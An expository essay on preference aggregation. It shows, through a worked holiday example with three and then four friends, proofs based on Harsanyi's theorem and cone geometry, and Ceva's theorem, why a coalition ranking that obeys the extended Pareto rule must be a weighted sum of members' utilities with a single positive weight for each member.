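# Why a group preference that obeys extended Pareto must give every member a positive weight

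## What does the extended Pareto rule ask of a group?

Preference aggregation is the part of social choice theory that studies how a group's ranking of its options depends on its members' rankings. Nearly every theory of aggregation includes some form of the Pareto principle, under which a group prefers one option to another if all its members do. The extended Pareto rule applies this idea to subgroups. If two groups with no members in common each consider one option at least as good as another, the combined group must as well, and if either group strictly prefers that option, so must the combined group.

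The extended Pareto rule is stricter than it looks. If every person and every group ranks risky options by expected utility, and some side conditions hold, the rule allows only one form of aggregation. Each person has a positive weight, and a group ranks options by the weighted sum of its members' utilities.

### Lotteries and utilities

The options are lotteries, which assign a probability to each possible outcome. A guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery that gives it probability one. Everyone accepts the same probabilities. Baucells and Samet (2018), in *Coalition preferences with individual prospects*, point out that this assumption sets aside the separate problem that a group whose members have different beliefs must give up either the Pareto rule or beliefs of its own.

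Suppose three friends, Ana, Ben and Chloe, are planning a holiday together. The four possible outcomes are no trip (N), a trip to a place all three like (P), and trips to two other places (A and B). Ana is indifferent between staying at home, going to A and going to B. Ben likes A exactly as much as P, and B no more than staying at home. Chloe likes B as much as P, and A no more than staying at home.

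Each friend has to rank the lotteries over these outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves. The standard theory of such rankings comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, and a ranking that satisfies their axioms is a vN-M preference. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, give four axioms:

- Completeness: of any two lotteries, one is at least as good as the other.
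- Transitivity: if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.
- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same chance of a third does not change which of the two is better.
- Continuity: if x is better than y and y is better than z, then some mixture of x and z is better than y, and some other mixture of them is worse than y.

These axioms are enough to turn a ranking into numbers. Take some outcome C that Ana ranks between N and P, a weekend at the coast perhaps. There is exactly one probability s at which she is indifferent between C for certain and a lottery that yields P with probability s and N otherwise. That probability is her utility for C, on a scale where N has 0 and P has 1. Now offer her a coin toss between C and another outcome D, whose utility is t. She can replace C and D by the lotteries that she finds equally good, and the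 whole thing reduces to a chance of (s + t)/2 of getting P. The utility of the coin toss is therefore the average of the two utilities. The same substitution works for any lottery x, and gives the expected utility formula

$$u(x) = \sum_{o} x(o)\,u(o),$$

where x(o) is the probability that x gives to outcome o. Ana prefers whichever lottery has the higher expected utility. On this scale the three friends have the following utilities.

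| | N | P | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Chloe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The choice of N and P as the ends of the scale was a convenience. Had Ben put N at 20 and P at 70, an outcome with utility 0.3 on the old scale would have 35 on the new one, since the conversion multiplies by 50 and adds 20. In general, if u represents a vN-M preference, so does

$$u'(x) = \alpha\,u(x) + \beta, \qquad \alpha > 0,$$

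and no other expected-utility representation exists. The zero and the unit are arbitrary. What does carry information is the ratio between two differences in one person's utility, because no change of scale alters it. A comparison between Ben's number for P and Ana's number for P carries none, at least until somebody supplies a reason for choosing one scale over another. This matters for everything that follows about weights: a weight multiplies a utility, so it has a meaning only relative to the scale on which that utility stands.

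### The ordinary Pareto conditions

The notation $x \succsim_i y$ means that person i finds x at least as good as y, $x \succ_i y$ means that i strictly prefers x, and $x \sim_i y$ means that i is indifferent. The subscript G marks the group's ranking. Three conditions are named after Pareto, and they apply in different cases.

Pareto indifference concerns only unanimous indifference:

$$x \sim_i y \text{ for all } i \;\Rightarrow\; x \sim_G y.$$

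Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that John Harsanyi used this version in 1955, when he proved that a group with a vN-M preference must rank lotteries by a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Weak Pareto concerns unanimous strict preference, and Mori (2026), in *The Impossibility of a Gerrymander-Proof Representative Democracy*, states it for every subpopulation of a society:

$$x \succ_i y \text{ for all } i \;\Rightarrow\; x \succ_G y.$$

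Strong Pareto, which Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, adopt as their requirement of benevolence, has two clauses:

$$x \succsim_i y \text{ for all } i \;\Rightarrow\; x \succsim_G y,$$

$$\text{and if also } x \succ_j y \text{ for some } j, \text{ then } x \succ_G y.$$

Strong Pareto implies both weak Pareto and Pareto indifference. Weak Pareto follows immediately. Pareto indifference follows from using the first clause of strong Pareto twice. If everyone is indifferent between x and y, the group must find x at least as good as y and y at least as good as x.

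The holiday example shows what the extra clause adds. Ana and Chloe are indifferent between a trip to A and no trip, while Ben prefers the trip. Neither Pareto indifference nor weak Pareto applies here, so a group that copied Ana's ranking, and was therefore indifferent too, would satisfy both. Strong Pareto requires the group to prefer the trip, because Ben prefers it and nobody prefers to stay home.

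### From one group to every coalition

Aggregation usually starts with a profile, which lists one preference for each member, and ends with a single ranking for the whole group. The extended Pareto rule needs a ranking for every coalition, meaning every non-empty set of members. With n members there are $2^n - 1$ coalitions. Ana, Ben and Chloe form seven: three single people (whose rankings the table already gives), three pairs, and the whole party.

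Only the party of three is going to travel, so it isn't obvious what a pair's ranking means. It could be the ranking Ben and Chloe would settle on if the decision were theirs alone. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, arrives at a reading that refers only to society as a whole, in which a subgroup's ranking is the one society would have if everyone outside the subgroup were indifferent between all the options. She brought in subgroups because most voting rules work in steps, first within smaller units and then across them.

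Extended Pareto links these rankings. For any two coalitions S and T that have no member in common, and for all lotteries x and y,

$$x \succsim_S y \;\text{ and }\; x \succsim_T y \;\Rightarrow\; x \succsim_{S \cup T} y,$$

$$x \succ_S y \;\text{ and }\; x \succsim_T y \;\Rightarrow\; x \succ_{S \cup T} y.$$

If both coalitions find x at least as good as y, so does their union. If one of them also strictly prefers x, their union strictly prefers it too. Dropping the second condition leaves weak extended Pareto, under which the pair of Ana and Ben could always have the same preferences as Ana.

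For a group of two people, the rule is the same as strong Pareto, since the group can only be split into its two members. For larger groups, the rule implies strong Pareto, which we can show by adding one member at a time. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each find x at least as good as y, then so does the pair of Ana and Ben, and so does the group of three when Chloe is added. If any of the three strictly prefers x to y, the group of three does too.

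The restriction to coalitions without common members matters because a rule that also covered overlapping coalitions would rule out simply adding members' utilities. Suppose that every coalition does add its members' utilities from the table, and compare a certain trip to A with a lottery that gives P with probability 0.4 and N otherwise. For Ana and Ben, the trip to A scores 0 + 1 = 1 and the lottery scores 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Ben and Chloe get the same totals, so both pairs prefer A. But for all three together, A still scores 1 while the lottery scores 1.2, so they prefer the lottery. Ben's high utility for A made both pairs prefer it, but it counts only once in the total for all three.

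Extended Pareto also differs from representative consistency, a condition Mori studies. That condition divides a group into blocks, replaces each member's ranking with the block's joint ranking, aggregates again, and requires the same result however the blocks are drawn. Mori proves that with three or more outcomes, no rule for aggregating vN-M preferences satisfies both this condition and strong Pareto. Extended Pareto is much easier to satisfy because it restricts the union's ranking only where the two coalitions agree. Where they disagree, the union's ranking may depend on more than the two coalitions' rankings.

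Baucells and Samet trace the rule to page 65 of a 1974 work by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik, most likely the chapter on preferences and utility in RAND's *Game Theory in Economics*, which came out in separate chapters. Dhillon made the rule an axiom for social welfare in the 1990s, and Baucells and Samet count her later work with Jean-François Mertens among the studies of it. Baucells and Sarin (2002), in *Group Decisions With Multiple Criteria*, wanted a committee to be able to build its joint ranking from compromises between two members at a time. Shapley returned to the subject in *Multiperson utility* (Baucells and Shapley, 2008), where coalitions may leave some options unranked. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi (2021), in *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences*, treated the rule as one case of a general principle of averaging that also covers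 the formation of beliefs.

### Three people as points in a plane

In the table of utilities, all three friends strictly prefer P to N, so they satisfy the condition that Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi call minimal agreement. It requires at least one pair of lotteries, $\overline{x}$ and $\underline{x}$, such that every member strictly prefers $\overline{x}$ to $\underline{x}$. The pair need not include anyone's favourite or worst outcome. The condition fails if one member is indifferent between all lotteries, or if two members have exactly opposite preferences.

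Minimal agreement supplies a common pair of end points for everybody's scale. Whatever utility $u_i$ a person starts with, the normalised utility is

$$\hat{u}_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x) - u_i(\underline{x})}{u_i(\overline{x}) - u_i(\underline{x})},$$

which gives the agreed worse lottery 0 and the agreed better lottery 1. The denominator is positive because the member strictly prefers $\overline{x}$. The numbers in the table are normalised utilities, with N as the worse lottery and P as the better. Normalising fixes the scale and nothing more. That all three friends have a 1 under P is no evidence that they would enjoy P equally.

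With N and P fixed, the values of A and B fully describe a friend's preference, so each friend is a point in a plane. Ana is at (0, 0), Ben at (1, 0) and Chloe at (0, 1).

```
value of B
   1 |  Chloe
     |
     |
     |
   0 |  Ana                   Ben
     +------------------------------
        0                     1     value of A
```

Other people's points could lie outside this triangle. Someone who liked A better than P would have a first coordinate above 1, and someone who liked A less than N would have a negative one. All the members prefer P to N, so the strict clause of extended Pareto makes every coalition prefer P to N, as Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi observe. A coalition's utility can therefore be normalised in the same way, which gives each coalition a point too.

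Comparing two lotteries divides the plane along a straight line, unless the comparison comes out the same at every point. Points on one side represent a preference for the first lottery, and points on the other side represent a preference for the second. For example, suppose the choice is between a coin toss between A and B and a lottery with a 40% chance of P and a 60% chance of N. A person at (a, b) values the coin toss at (a + b)/2 and the alternative at 0.4, so the line is a + b = 0.8. Ben and Chloe both value the coin toss at 0.5, so they prefer it and their points lie beyond the line. Extended Pareto then requires the pair to prefer the coin toss too, so their joint point must also lie beyond the line.

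A for certain and B for certain lie on opposite sides of the dividing line a = b. Ben prefers A and Chloe prefers B, so extended Pareto does not determine the pair's preference. The pair may prefer A, prefer B, or be indifferent.

Suppose that Ben and Chloe, as a pair, value A and B equally, at 0.5 each, and that the party of three must choose between a coin toss between P and A and a guaranteed trip to B. Ana prefers the coin toss, by 0.5 to 0, and so does Ben, by 1 to 0. Chloe prefers B, by 1 to 0.5, so the three are not unanimous and strong Pareto does not apply. But Ben and Chloe as a pair prefer the coin toss, by 0.75 to 0.5. Since Ana does too, extended Pareto requires the party to choose the coin toss over Chloe's objection.

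A group can also break the rule with a compromise that seems sensible. Baucells and Sarin describe two people who value sums of money on a scale from 0 for nothing to 1 for 1,000 dollars. One values 200 dollars at 0.20 and 500 dollars at 0.50, while the other values them at 0.40 and 0.75. As a pair, they agree on 0.32 for 200 dollars and 0.55 for 500 dollars. Both figures lie between the two personal ones and seem reasonable, but they break the rule when the pair compares two lotteries. The first offers a 60% chance of 500 dollars and otherwise nothing. The second offers a 75% chance of 200 dollars, a 12% chance of 1,000 dollars and otherwise nothing.

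| | First lottery | Second lottery |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| The other | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| The pair | 0.33 | 0.36 |

Both people prefer the first lottery, but the pair as a group prefers the second. Once they have agreed on a value of 0.55 for 500 dollars, only a value of 0.24 for 200 dollars avoids every such conflict.

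## Why must the group use a weighted sum, and why can no weight be zero?

The argument that derived strong Pareto from extended Pareto for Ana, Ben and Chloe, adding one friend at a time, extends by induction to a coalition of any size. Strong Pareto holds trivially for a single member. Suppose it holds for every coalition of k members, and take k + 1 people who all find x at least as good as y. Split them into one person and the other k. Both parts find x at least as good as y, and if anyone strictly prefers x, the part containing that person does too. By extended Pareto, the whole coalition then finds x at least as good as y, and strictly prefers x if anyone in it does.

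So every coalition, including the whole group, has a vN-M preference that obeys strong Pareto with respect to its own members. This is enough to determine the form of any one coalition's preference, so we can ignore the smaller coalitions inside it for now.

### Harsanyi's theorem

Let $u_1, \dots, u_n$ be expected-utility representations of the members' preferences and $u_G$ one of the group's. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, showed that if the group obeys Pareto indifference, there are numbers $a_1, \dots, a_n$ and b such that, for every lottery x,

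$$u_G(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i\,u_i(x) + b.$$

The constant b only moves the zero of the group's scale and affects no comparison.

Why a sum, and not a product, or the utility of whoever does worst? Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain it with fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both put coconuts at zero. In one gamble, heads gives each of them the fruit they like and tails gives both a coconut. In another, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, while tails gives Bob a strawberry and Ann a coconut. Ann has an even chance of an apple either way, and Bob an even chance of a strawberry. Both are indifferent, so the group must be indifferent too. Write W(a, s) for the group's utility when Ann's utility is a and Bob's is s, with W(0, 0) = 0. Then

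$$\tfrac12 W(a,s) + \tfrac12 W(0,0) = \tfrac12 W(a,0) + \tfrac12 W(0,s),$$

and therefore W(a, s) = W(a, 0) + W(0, s). A group that multiplied the two utilities would prefer the first gamble, in which the two people's fortunes rise and fall together. It might have a reason for that, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes, but neither Ann nor Bob shares the preference, and Pareto indifference forbids it.

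The argument relies on outcomes that make one person better or worse off and leave the other at zero. Harsanyi's proof relied on a similar unstated assumption. According to Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, Michael Resnik pointed this out in 1983, and Harsanyi stated the assumption openly only in 1992. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk keep the assumption because they think ethical theory may consider situations that are merely logically possible. This defence is fair for a theory of the good but weak for a group choosing among three trips that everybody shares. If two of the travellers had identical tastes, no trip could please one and leave the other indifferent.

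The theorem turned out not to need the hidden assumption, which D'Aspremont and Mongin's *A Welfarist Version of Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem* identifies as independent prospects. Under this assumption, each member has a pair of lotteries that matters to that member alone. Without it, the theorem still holds but no longer guarantees that the weights are unique. Coulhon and Mongin's *Social Choice Theory in the Case of Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities* (1989) calls Harsanyi's initial proof faulty, but it describes Resnik's counterexamples as only alleged and gives a new proof of the same conclusion. Several other proofs had already appeared by then. Zoltan Domotor published one in 1979, and Fishburn's *On Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* gave another in 1984, both in a very general setting. Border's *More on Harsanyi's utilitarian cardinal welfare theorem* (1985) gave a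 short geometric proof that separates two sets by a plane.

### Signs of the weights

Pareto indifference does not require the weights to be positive. Suppose that the party of three values N at 0, P at 1, and A and B at 0.6 each. These values are a weighted sum of the friends' utilities, with weight −0.2 for Ana and 0.6 each for Ben and Chloe, so the party obeys Pareto indifference. Now suppose it must choose between a 55% chance of P (and otherwise no trip) and a coin toss between A and B. Ana values the chance of P at 0.55 and the coin toss at 0, while Ben and Chloe each value them at 0.55 and 0.5. All three prefer the chance of P, but the party picks the coin toss because it values the coin toss at 0.6 and the chance of P at only 0.55.

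Stronger Pareto conditions narrow the choice of weights:

| The group obeys | There are weights that are |
|---|---|
| Pareto indifference | of any sign |
| The first clause of strong Pareto | all zero or above |
| Strong Pareto | all above zero |

De Meyer and Mongin (1995), in *A note on affine aggregation*, prove all three results by one method. They also prove the converse of each, that a group using weights of the kind on the right obeys the condition on the left. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk note that Harsanyi suggested a strong version of the Pareto condition in a 1955 footnote. De Meyer and Mongin think Domotor was probably the first to attempt a full answer about the signs of the weights, and they credit Fishburn with the result for non-negative weights.

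Weak Pareto, which applies only when everyone has the same strict preference, is missing from the table because it may never apply. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2025) uses an example from the economist John Weymark with three outcomes. One member wants the first outcome to be as likely as possible, and the other wants it to be as unlikely as possible. The group cares only about the probability of the third. No lottery is strictly better than another for both members, so the group cannot violate weak Pareto. Yet both members are indifferent between the second and third outcomes while the group is not, so no weighted sum of their utilities gives the group's ranking.

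Adding Pareto indifference to weak Pareto doesn't solve the problem. In a second example from De Meyer and Mongin, one member is indifferent between all options and the group reverses the other member's preferences. Again, the members never all strictly prefer one option to another, and the only possible weight for the other member is negative. Minimal agreement rules out both examples, and combined with weak Pareto it yields a weighted sum with non-negative weights, at least one of them positive. Some weights can still be zero. The three friends satisfy minimal agreement, and a party that copied Ben's preferences would obey weak Pareto while giving the other two friends zero weight.

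### Proof that strong Pareto gives positive weights

Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. (This is for convenience. De Meyer and Mongin need only that mixing lotteries mixes the utilities in the same proportions.) Choose one outcome, say N, and shift every utility so that N has the value 0 for each member and for the group. A utility is then a list of the values of the other outcomes, which makes it a vector u. If d lists how much more probable each of those outcomes is under x than under y, then

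$$u(x) - u(y) = u \cdot d.$$

Any vector d, once scaled down, gives the differences between two lotteries x and y in the probabilities of the outcomes other than N. Let y give every outcome the same probability. To get x, add εd to the probabilities of the outcomes other than N, and adjust N's probability so that the total is still 1. If ε is positive and small enough, no probability falls below zero. It is therefore enough to find a suitable direction d to get two lotteries on which a group violates strong Pareto.

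Let K be the set of all combinations $\sum a_i u_i$ with every $a_i \geq 0$. K is a cone, since any positive multiple of a vector in K is also in K. Let C be the set of vectors in K that can be written with every $a_i > 0$. C is the relative interior of K, which is K without its boundary within the smallest linear subspace that contains it.

If a vector can be written with all positive coefficients, a small move in any direction that the members' utilities span changes those coefficients only slightly, so they stay positive and the vector is not on an edge. Conversely, if v is not on an edge, then $v - \varepsilon(u_1 + \dots + u_n)$ is still in K for some small positive ε. That vector can be written with non-negative coefficients, and adding ε to each gives v with positive coefficients.

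With the holiday outcomes in the order P, A, B, Ana's utility vector is (1, 0, 0), Ben's is (1, 1, 0) and Chloe's is (1, 0, 1). K is an infinite three-sided pyramid with its tip at the origin. Its cross-section where the value of P is 1 is the triangle whose corners are the three friends' vectors, and C corresponds to the inside of that triangle.

Now suppose the group obeys strong Pareto but $u_G$ is not in C. Then $u_G$ lies either outside the cone or on an edge.

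**Outside the cone.** K is closed and convex, so it has a point p closest to $u_G$. Let $d = p - u_G$. For every v in K,

$$d \cdot (v - p) \geq 0,$$

because otherwise a short step from p towards v would bring us closer to $u_G$ without leaving K. Both 0 and 2p belong to K. Putting v = 0 gives $d \cdot p \leq 0$, and putting v = 2p gives $d \cdot p \geq 0$, so $d \cdot p = 0$. It follows that $d \cdot v \geq 0$ for every v in K, and in particular $d \cdot u_i \geq 0$ for every member i. For the group, on the other hand,

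$$d \cdot u_G = d \cdot p - d \cdot d = -\,d \cdot d < 0.$$

We can turn d into a pair of lotteries x and y such that every member finds x at least as good as y, but the group strictly prefers y. This violates the first clause of strong Pareto.

Suppose $u_G$ lies on an edge of K. By the supporting hyperplane theorem, some plane through $u_G$ has K on one side and does not contain all of K. So there is a d with $d \cdot v \geq d \cdot u_G$ for every v in K, and with strict inequality for some v. Since 0 and $2u_G$ are both in K, substituting them for v gives $d \cdot u_G = 0$. Hence $d \cdot u_i \geq 0$ for every member. The inequality is strict for at least one member, since otherwise $d \cdot v$ would be zero for every combination v of the members' utilities. In the corresponding pair of lotteries, everyone finds x at least as good as y and someone strictly prefers x, but the group is indifferent,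 which violates the second clause of extended Pareto.

Neither case is possible, so $u_G$ lies in C and positive weights exist. The first case used only the first clause of strong Pareto, and so it also proves the result for non-negative weights. ∎

Comparing a 50% chance of P, and otherwise no trip, with a coin toss between A and B illustrates both cases. Ana strictly prefers the chance of P, while Ben and Chloe value both options at 0.5 and are indifferent. The party that values A and B at 0.6 each lies outside the cone and prefers the toss. A party that values them at 0.5 each lies on the edge between Ben and Chloe, and it is indifferent even though Ana prefers the chance of P and nobody prefers the toss.

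### Ana beside Ben

The holiday example shows more quickly why no weight can be zero. If Ana's weight were zero, the pair of Ana and Ben would rank everything as Ben does. Ben likes P and A equally, so the pair would be indifferent between them. But Ana strictly prefers P, and she and Ben are coalitions with no member in common, so the strict clause of extended Pareto requires the pair to strictly prefer P.

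Any positive weight for Ana removes the contradiction. If her weight is 0.001 and Ben's is 1, P scores 1.001 and A scores 1. This does not settle whether so small a weight gives Ana any real influence.

The requirement that weights be positive is more delicate than the requirement of a weighted sum. Nascimento studies groups that nearly obey the Pareto conditions. Let the group's utility run from 0 to 1 and allow it a margin of error ε, so that whenever everyone finds x at least as good as y,

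$$u_G(x) \geq u_G(y) - \varepsilon.$$

Nascimento proves that the group's utility for every lottery is then within ε/2 of some weighted sum with non-negative weights, plus a constant. With finitely many outcomes, the distance to the nearest such sum is exactly half the group's worst violation. For example, the worst violation of the party that values A and B at 0.6 each is the 0.1 by which it prefers the coin toss to the 50% chance of P. Half of Ben's utility plus half of Chloe's, plus 0.05, gives 0.05 for N, 1.05 for P, and 0.55 for each of A and B. Each of these values differs from the party's utility by 0.05.

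So a small lapse from Pareto moves a group only slightly away from a weighted sum. But if the strict clause allows any error at all, weights no longer have to be positive. Nascimento adapts another of Weymark's examples, in which the group copies one member and gives the other no weight. This group breaks strong Pareto but satisfies the version with a margin of error, however small the margin is. The same is true if Ana and Ben's group preference copies Ben's, so the version with a margin allows Ana zero weight just as it allows her a very small one.

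### When several sets of weights fit

A fourth friend, Dan, joins the party. He values N at 0, P at 1, and A and B at 0.5 each, so his utility is exactly the average of Ben's and Chloe's. Suppose that the party adds up everyone's utility but counts Dan's twice. Its total is 5 for P, 2 for A and 2 for B. Other weights produce the same totals:

| Ana | Ben | Chloe | Dan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
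| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | −2 |

All four rows describe the same ranking of lotteries, which obeys strong Pareto because the weights in the first row are all positive. Dan's weight is zero in the second row and negative in the fourth, but this doesn't mean that the party ignores his wishes or acts against them. The contradiction used for Ana can't be repeated for Dan, because it would need two lotteries between which Dan has a preference and the others are indifferent. Whenever Ben and Chloe are both indifferent, Dan is too.

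Strong Pareto therefore implies that at least one set of positive weights represents the group's ranking. When the members' utilities are linearly dependent, meaning that one of them is a combination of the others, sets with zeros or negative numbers may also represent it. *Aggregation for general populations without continuity or completeness* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2017) accordingly says only that the weights "can be chosen" strictly positive. Pivato's *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* drops this qualification when it condenses Weymark's results into one theorem, in which the coefficients under strong Pareto "are positive". With Dan in the party, that is true only of the first of the four rows.

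Dan's tastes make the arithmetic easy, but any fourth friend would have caused the same problem. With the utility of N set to zero, a utility over four outcomes consists of three numbers, and at most three vectors of three numbers can be linearly independent. In general, a group with at least as many members as there are outcomes always has linearly dependent utilities. An electorate choosing among a dozen policies has far more voters than policies, so its utilities are linearly dependent.

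Independent prospects restores uniqueness. The condition requires, for each member i, two lotteries $x^i$ and $y^i$ between which i is not indifferent and everyone else is. Substituting them into the weighted sum makes all the other members' terms cancel, which leaves

$$a_i = \frac{u_G(x^i) - u_G(y^i)}{u_i(x^i) - u_i(y^i)}.$$

Once the utility scales are fixed, each weight has only one possible value. Changing the unit of the group's scale can only multiply all the weights by the same positive factor. If i prefers $x^i$ and everyone else is indifferent, the group must prefer $x^i$ by strong Pareto, so the numerator and denominator in the formula are both positive. Under independent prospects, every set of weights that fits the group's ranking is therefore positive.

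The condition is equivalent to linear independence. A direction d that is neutral for everyone except i, with $d \cdot u_j = 0$ for every other member j and $d \cdot u_i \neq 0$, exists exactly when $u_i$ is not a linear combination of the other members' utilities. The original three friends meet this condition. Only Ben cares about the choice between A and N, only Chloe cares about the choice between B and N, and only Ana cares about the choice between a 50% chance of P and a coin toss between A and B. If the party's utility is 0 for N, 1 for P, a for A and b for B, then Ben's weight is a, Chloe's is b, and Ana's is 1 − a − b. The party's ranking of lotteries therefore determines the weights.

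With Dan in the party, this is no longer possible from the party's ranking alone. But Ana and Dan have linearly independent utilities, so the pair's ranking fixes the ratio between their two weights. Applying strong Pareto separately to the pair and to the party does not ensure that this ratio matches the weights the party uses.

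## What follows when the rule covers every coalition?

When Dan is in the party, its ranking doesn't determine his weight. If Ana's weight is 1, Dan's can be anything between 0 and 4, with everyone's weight positive, and still fit the party's totals of 5 for P and 2 each for A and B. Suppose that Ana and Dan, as a pair, rank lotteries as if his weight were ten times hers. The pair and the party then each obey strong Pareto with respect to their own members, but together they break the extended rule. Suppose the choice is between a coin toss between A and B and a 42% chance of P. On a scale where P is worth 1, Ana and Dan as a pair value the toss at 5/11, or about 0.45, and Ben and Chloe as a pair value it at 0.5, whatever their relative weights. Both pairs prefer the toss, but the party values it at only 0.4 and prefers the chance of P.

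The extended rule constrains how the rankings of different coalitions relate to each other. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi work out how strong this constraint is for a single fixed profile. They first show where the ranking of a union lies relative to the rankings of its two parts, and then show that the same list of weights must work for every coalition.

### A union lies between its parts

Assume minimal agreement, so that every coalition has a normalised utility and therefore a point. Let S and T be coalitions with no member in common, and treat each as if it were one person. For these two "people", extended Pareto is the same as strong Pareto, and the cone argument gives positive numbers α and β such that

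$$u_{S \cup T} = \alpha\,\hat{u}_S + \beta\,\hat{u}_T$$

represents the union's ranking. Both normalised utilities give 0 to the agreed worse lottery and 1 to the agreed better one, so this sum gives them 0 and α + β. Dividing by α + β normalises it:

$$\hat{u}_{S \cup T} = \lambda\,\hat{u}_S + (1 - \lambda)\,\hat{u}_T, \qquad 0 < \lambda < 1.$$

Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi call this property strict weighted averaging. Geometrically, the union's point lies on the line segment between the points of its two parts, excluding the endpoints. Weak extended Pareto also allows the endpoints. The converse also holds, because if S and T both find x at least as good as y, then x has at least as high a value as y under any weighted average of their utilities. The value of x is strictly higher if either coalition strictly prefers x and its utility has positive weight. Under minimal agreement, then, extended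 Pareto and strict weighted averaging are equivalent.

The published proof has a small gap here. It uses Farkas's lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, to find two lotteries that S and T rank one way and the union ranks the other way. Such lotteries exist only if the union's utility lies outside the cone. If the union copies S, its utility lies on the edge of the cone, so the lemma does not rule this case out. The strict clause excludes it, just as it excluded a group preference for Ana and Ben that copied Ben's.

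The same λ has to apply to every outcome. When the two people agreed on 0.55 for 500 dollars, they settled a fifth of the way from one person's value to the other's. They therefore had to settle a fifth of the way for 200 dollars too, which gave 0.24.

For any single merger, λ can be any number between 0 and 1. But a party of three can form in three ways, by adding any one of the friends to the other two, and all three must lead to the same point.

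### One weight for each member

The second step needs richness, the condition that the normalised utilities do not all lie on one line. Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi prove that under richness, minimal agreement and extended Pareto, each member i has a weight w(i) > 0 such that, for every coalition S,

$$\hat{u}_S = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} w(i)\,\hat{u}_i}{\sum_{i \in S} w(i)}.$$

The weights are unique up to multiplication by a common positive factor.

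It may help to think of physical weights. Put a mass of w(i) at each member's point. The point of any coalition is then the centre of mass of its members, and when two coalitions merge, each pulls the joint point towards itself in proportion to its total mass. The λ of the first step is no longer free:

$$\lambda = \frac{\sum_{i \in S} w(i)}{\sum_{i \in S} w(i) + \sum_{i \in T} w(i)}.$$

The denominator in a coalition's formula does not affect how the coalition ranks lotteries, so each coalition also ranks them by the sum of its members' $w(i)\,\hat{u}_i$. In other words, we can choose a unit for each person's utility so that every coalition ranks lotteries by adding its members' utilities.

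The numbers w(i) still depend on the two lotteries used to normalise the utilities. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe have weights 1, 2 and 3 on the scale that runs from N to P. All three also prefer a coin toss between P and A to no trip, so the toss could have marked the top of the scale instead of P. Its value on the old scale is 0.5 for Ana, 1 for Ben and 0.5 for Chloe. On the new scale, the weights become 1, 4 and 3, which keeps every product $w(i)\,\hat{u}_i$ the same up to a common factor, so all seven coalitions rank lotteries as before.

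Hamze Bajgiran and Owhadi's result is more accurately described as a stronger conclusion from stronger premises than as a generalisation of Harsanyi's theorem, which is how they present it. Harsanyi's theorem covers a group that has a single ranking and no rankings for its subgroups, and theirs does not. Applying Harsanyi's theorem to each coalition in turn, with strong Pareto to make the weights positive, would give a separate list of weights for each coalition. Ana might then count for half as much as Ben when the two are alone and for five times as much in the party. Under extended Pareto, the ratio between two people's weights is the same in every coalition that contains them both.

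Covering every coalition also helps make the weights unique. The party's ranking alone left Dan's weight open, but the ratio of Ana's weight to Dan's in their two-person coalition must now hold in the party too. This matters most for large groups. Twenty people form 190 pairs and more than a million coalitions, but nineteen ratios determine all of the rankings. Richness can easily hold for an electorate with far more voters than policies, whereas independent prospects cannot.

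The theorem gives unique weights for a complete list of coalition rankings, so somebody has to know how the pairs would rank the options, and the theorem provides no way to observe this. A party that travels reveals something about its ranking, but the ranking that Ana and Dan would have as a pair may never show up in any choice.

### Three lines through one point

Why can't each pair strike its own bargain? Let the three original friends have weights 1, 2 and 3. The formula gives their coalitions these values:

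| Coalition | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 2/3 | 0 |
| Ben and Chloe | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| Ana and Chloe | 0 | 3/4 |
| All three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

There are three ways to split the party into one friend and a pair. By the first step, the party's point must lie on the line from Chloe to (2/3, 0), the line from Ana to (2/5, 3/5), and the line from Ben to (0, 3/4). Any two of these lines cross at a single point, which fixes the party's position, so the third line must pass through that point too. Here all three meet at (1/3, 1/2). If the pairs had chosen their positions independently, the three lines would almost certainly not have met at one point.

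To find the condition for a meeting, write r for Ben's weight divided by Ana's when the two are a pair, s for Chloe's divided by Ben's, and t for Ana's divided by Chloe's. The party's utility is an average

$$k_1\,\hat{u}_{\text{Ana}} + k_2\,\hat{u}_{\text{Ben}} + k_3\,\hat{u}_{\text{Chloe}}, \qquad k_1 + k_2 + k_3 = 1,$$

and because the three points form a proper triangle, only one set of positive numbers k fits. Now start from the point for Ana and Ben and move along the line towards Chloe. The move adds more and more of Chloe's utility but leaves the proportion between Ana's share and Ben's unchanged, so $k_2/k_1 = r$. The other two lines give $k_3/k_2 = s$ and $k_1/k_3 = t$ in the same way. Multiplying the three equations, everything on one side cancels:

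$$r\,s\,t = \frac{k_2}{k_1} \cdot \frac{k_3}{k_2} \cdot \frac{k_1}{k_3} = 1.$$

This is Ceva's theorem, a result in plane geometry about lines from the corners of a triangle to the opposite sides. Conversely, if the product is 1, the three lines meet. Baucells and Shapley describe this sort of consistency as a "no arbitrage" condition on comparisons between people. With weights 1, 2 and 3, the ratios are 2, 3/2 and 1/3, and their product is 1. Whenever the product is 1, weights of 1 for Ana, r for Ben and rs for Chloe give the correct ratio for all three pairs.

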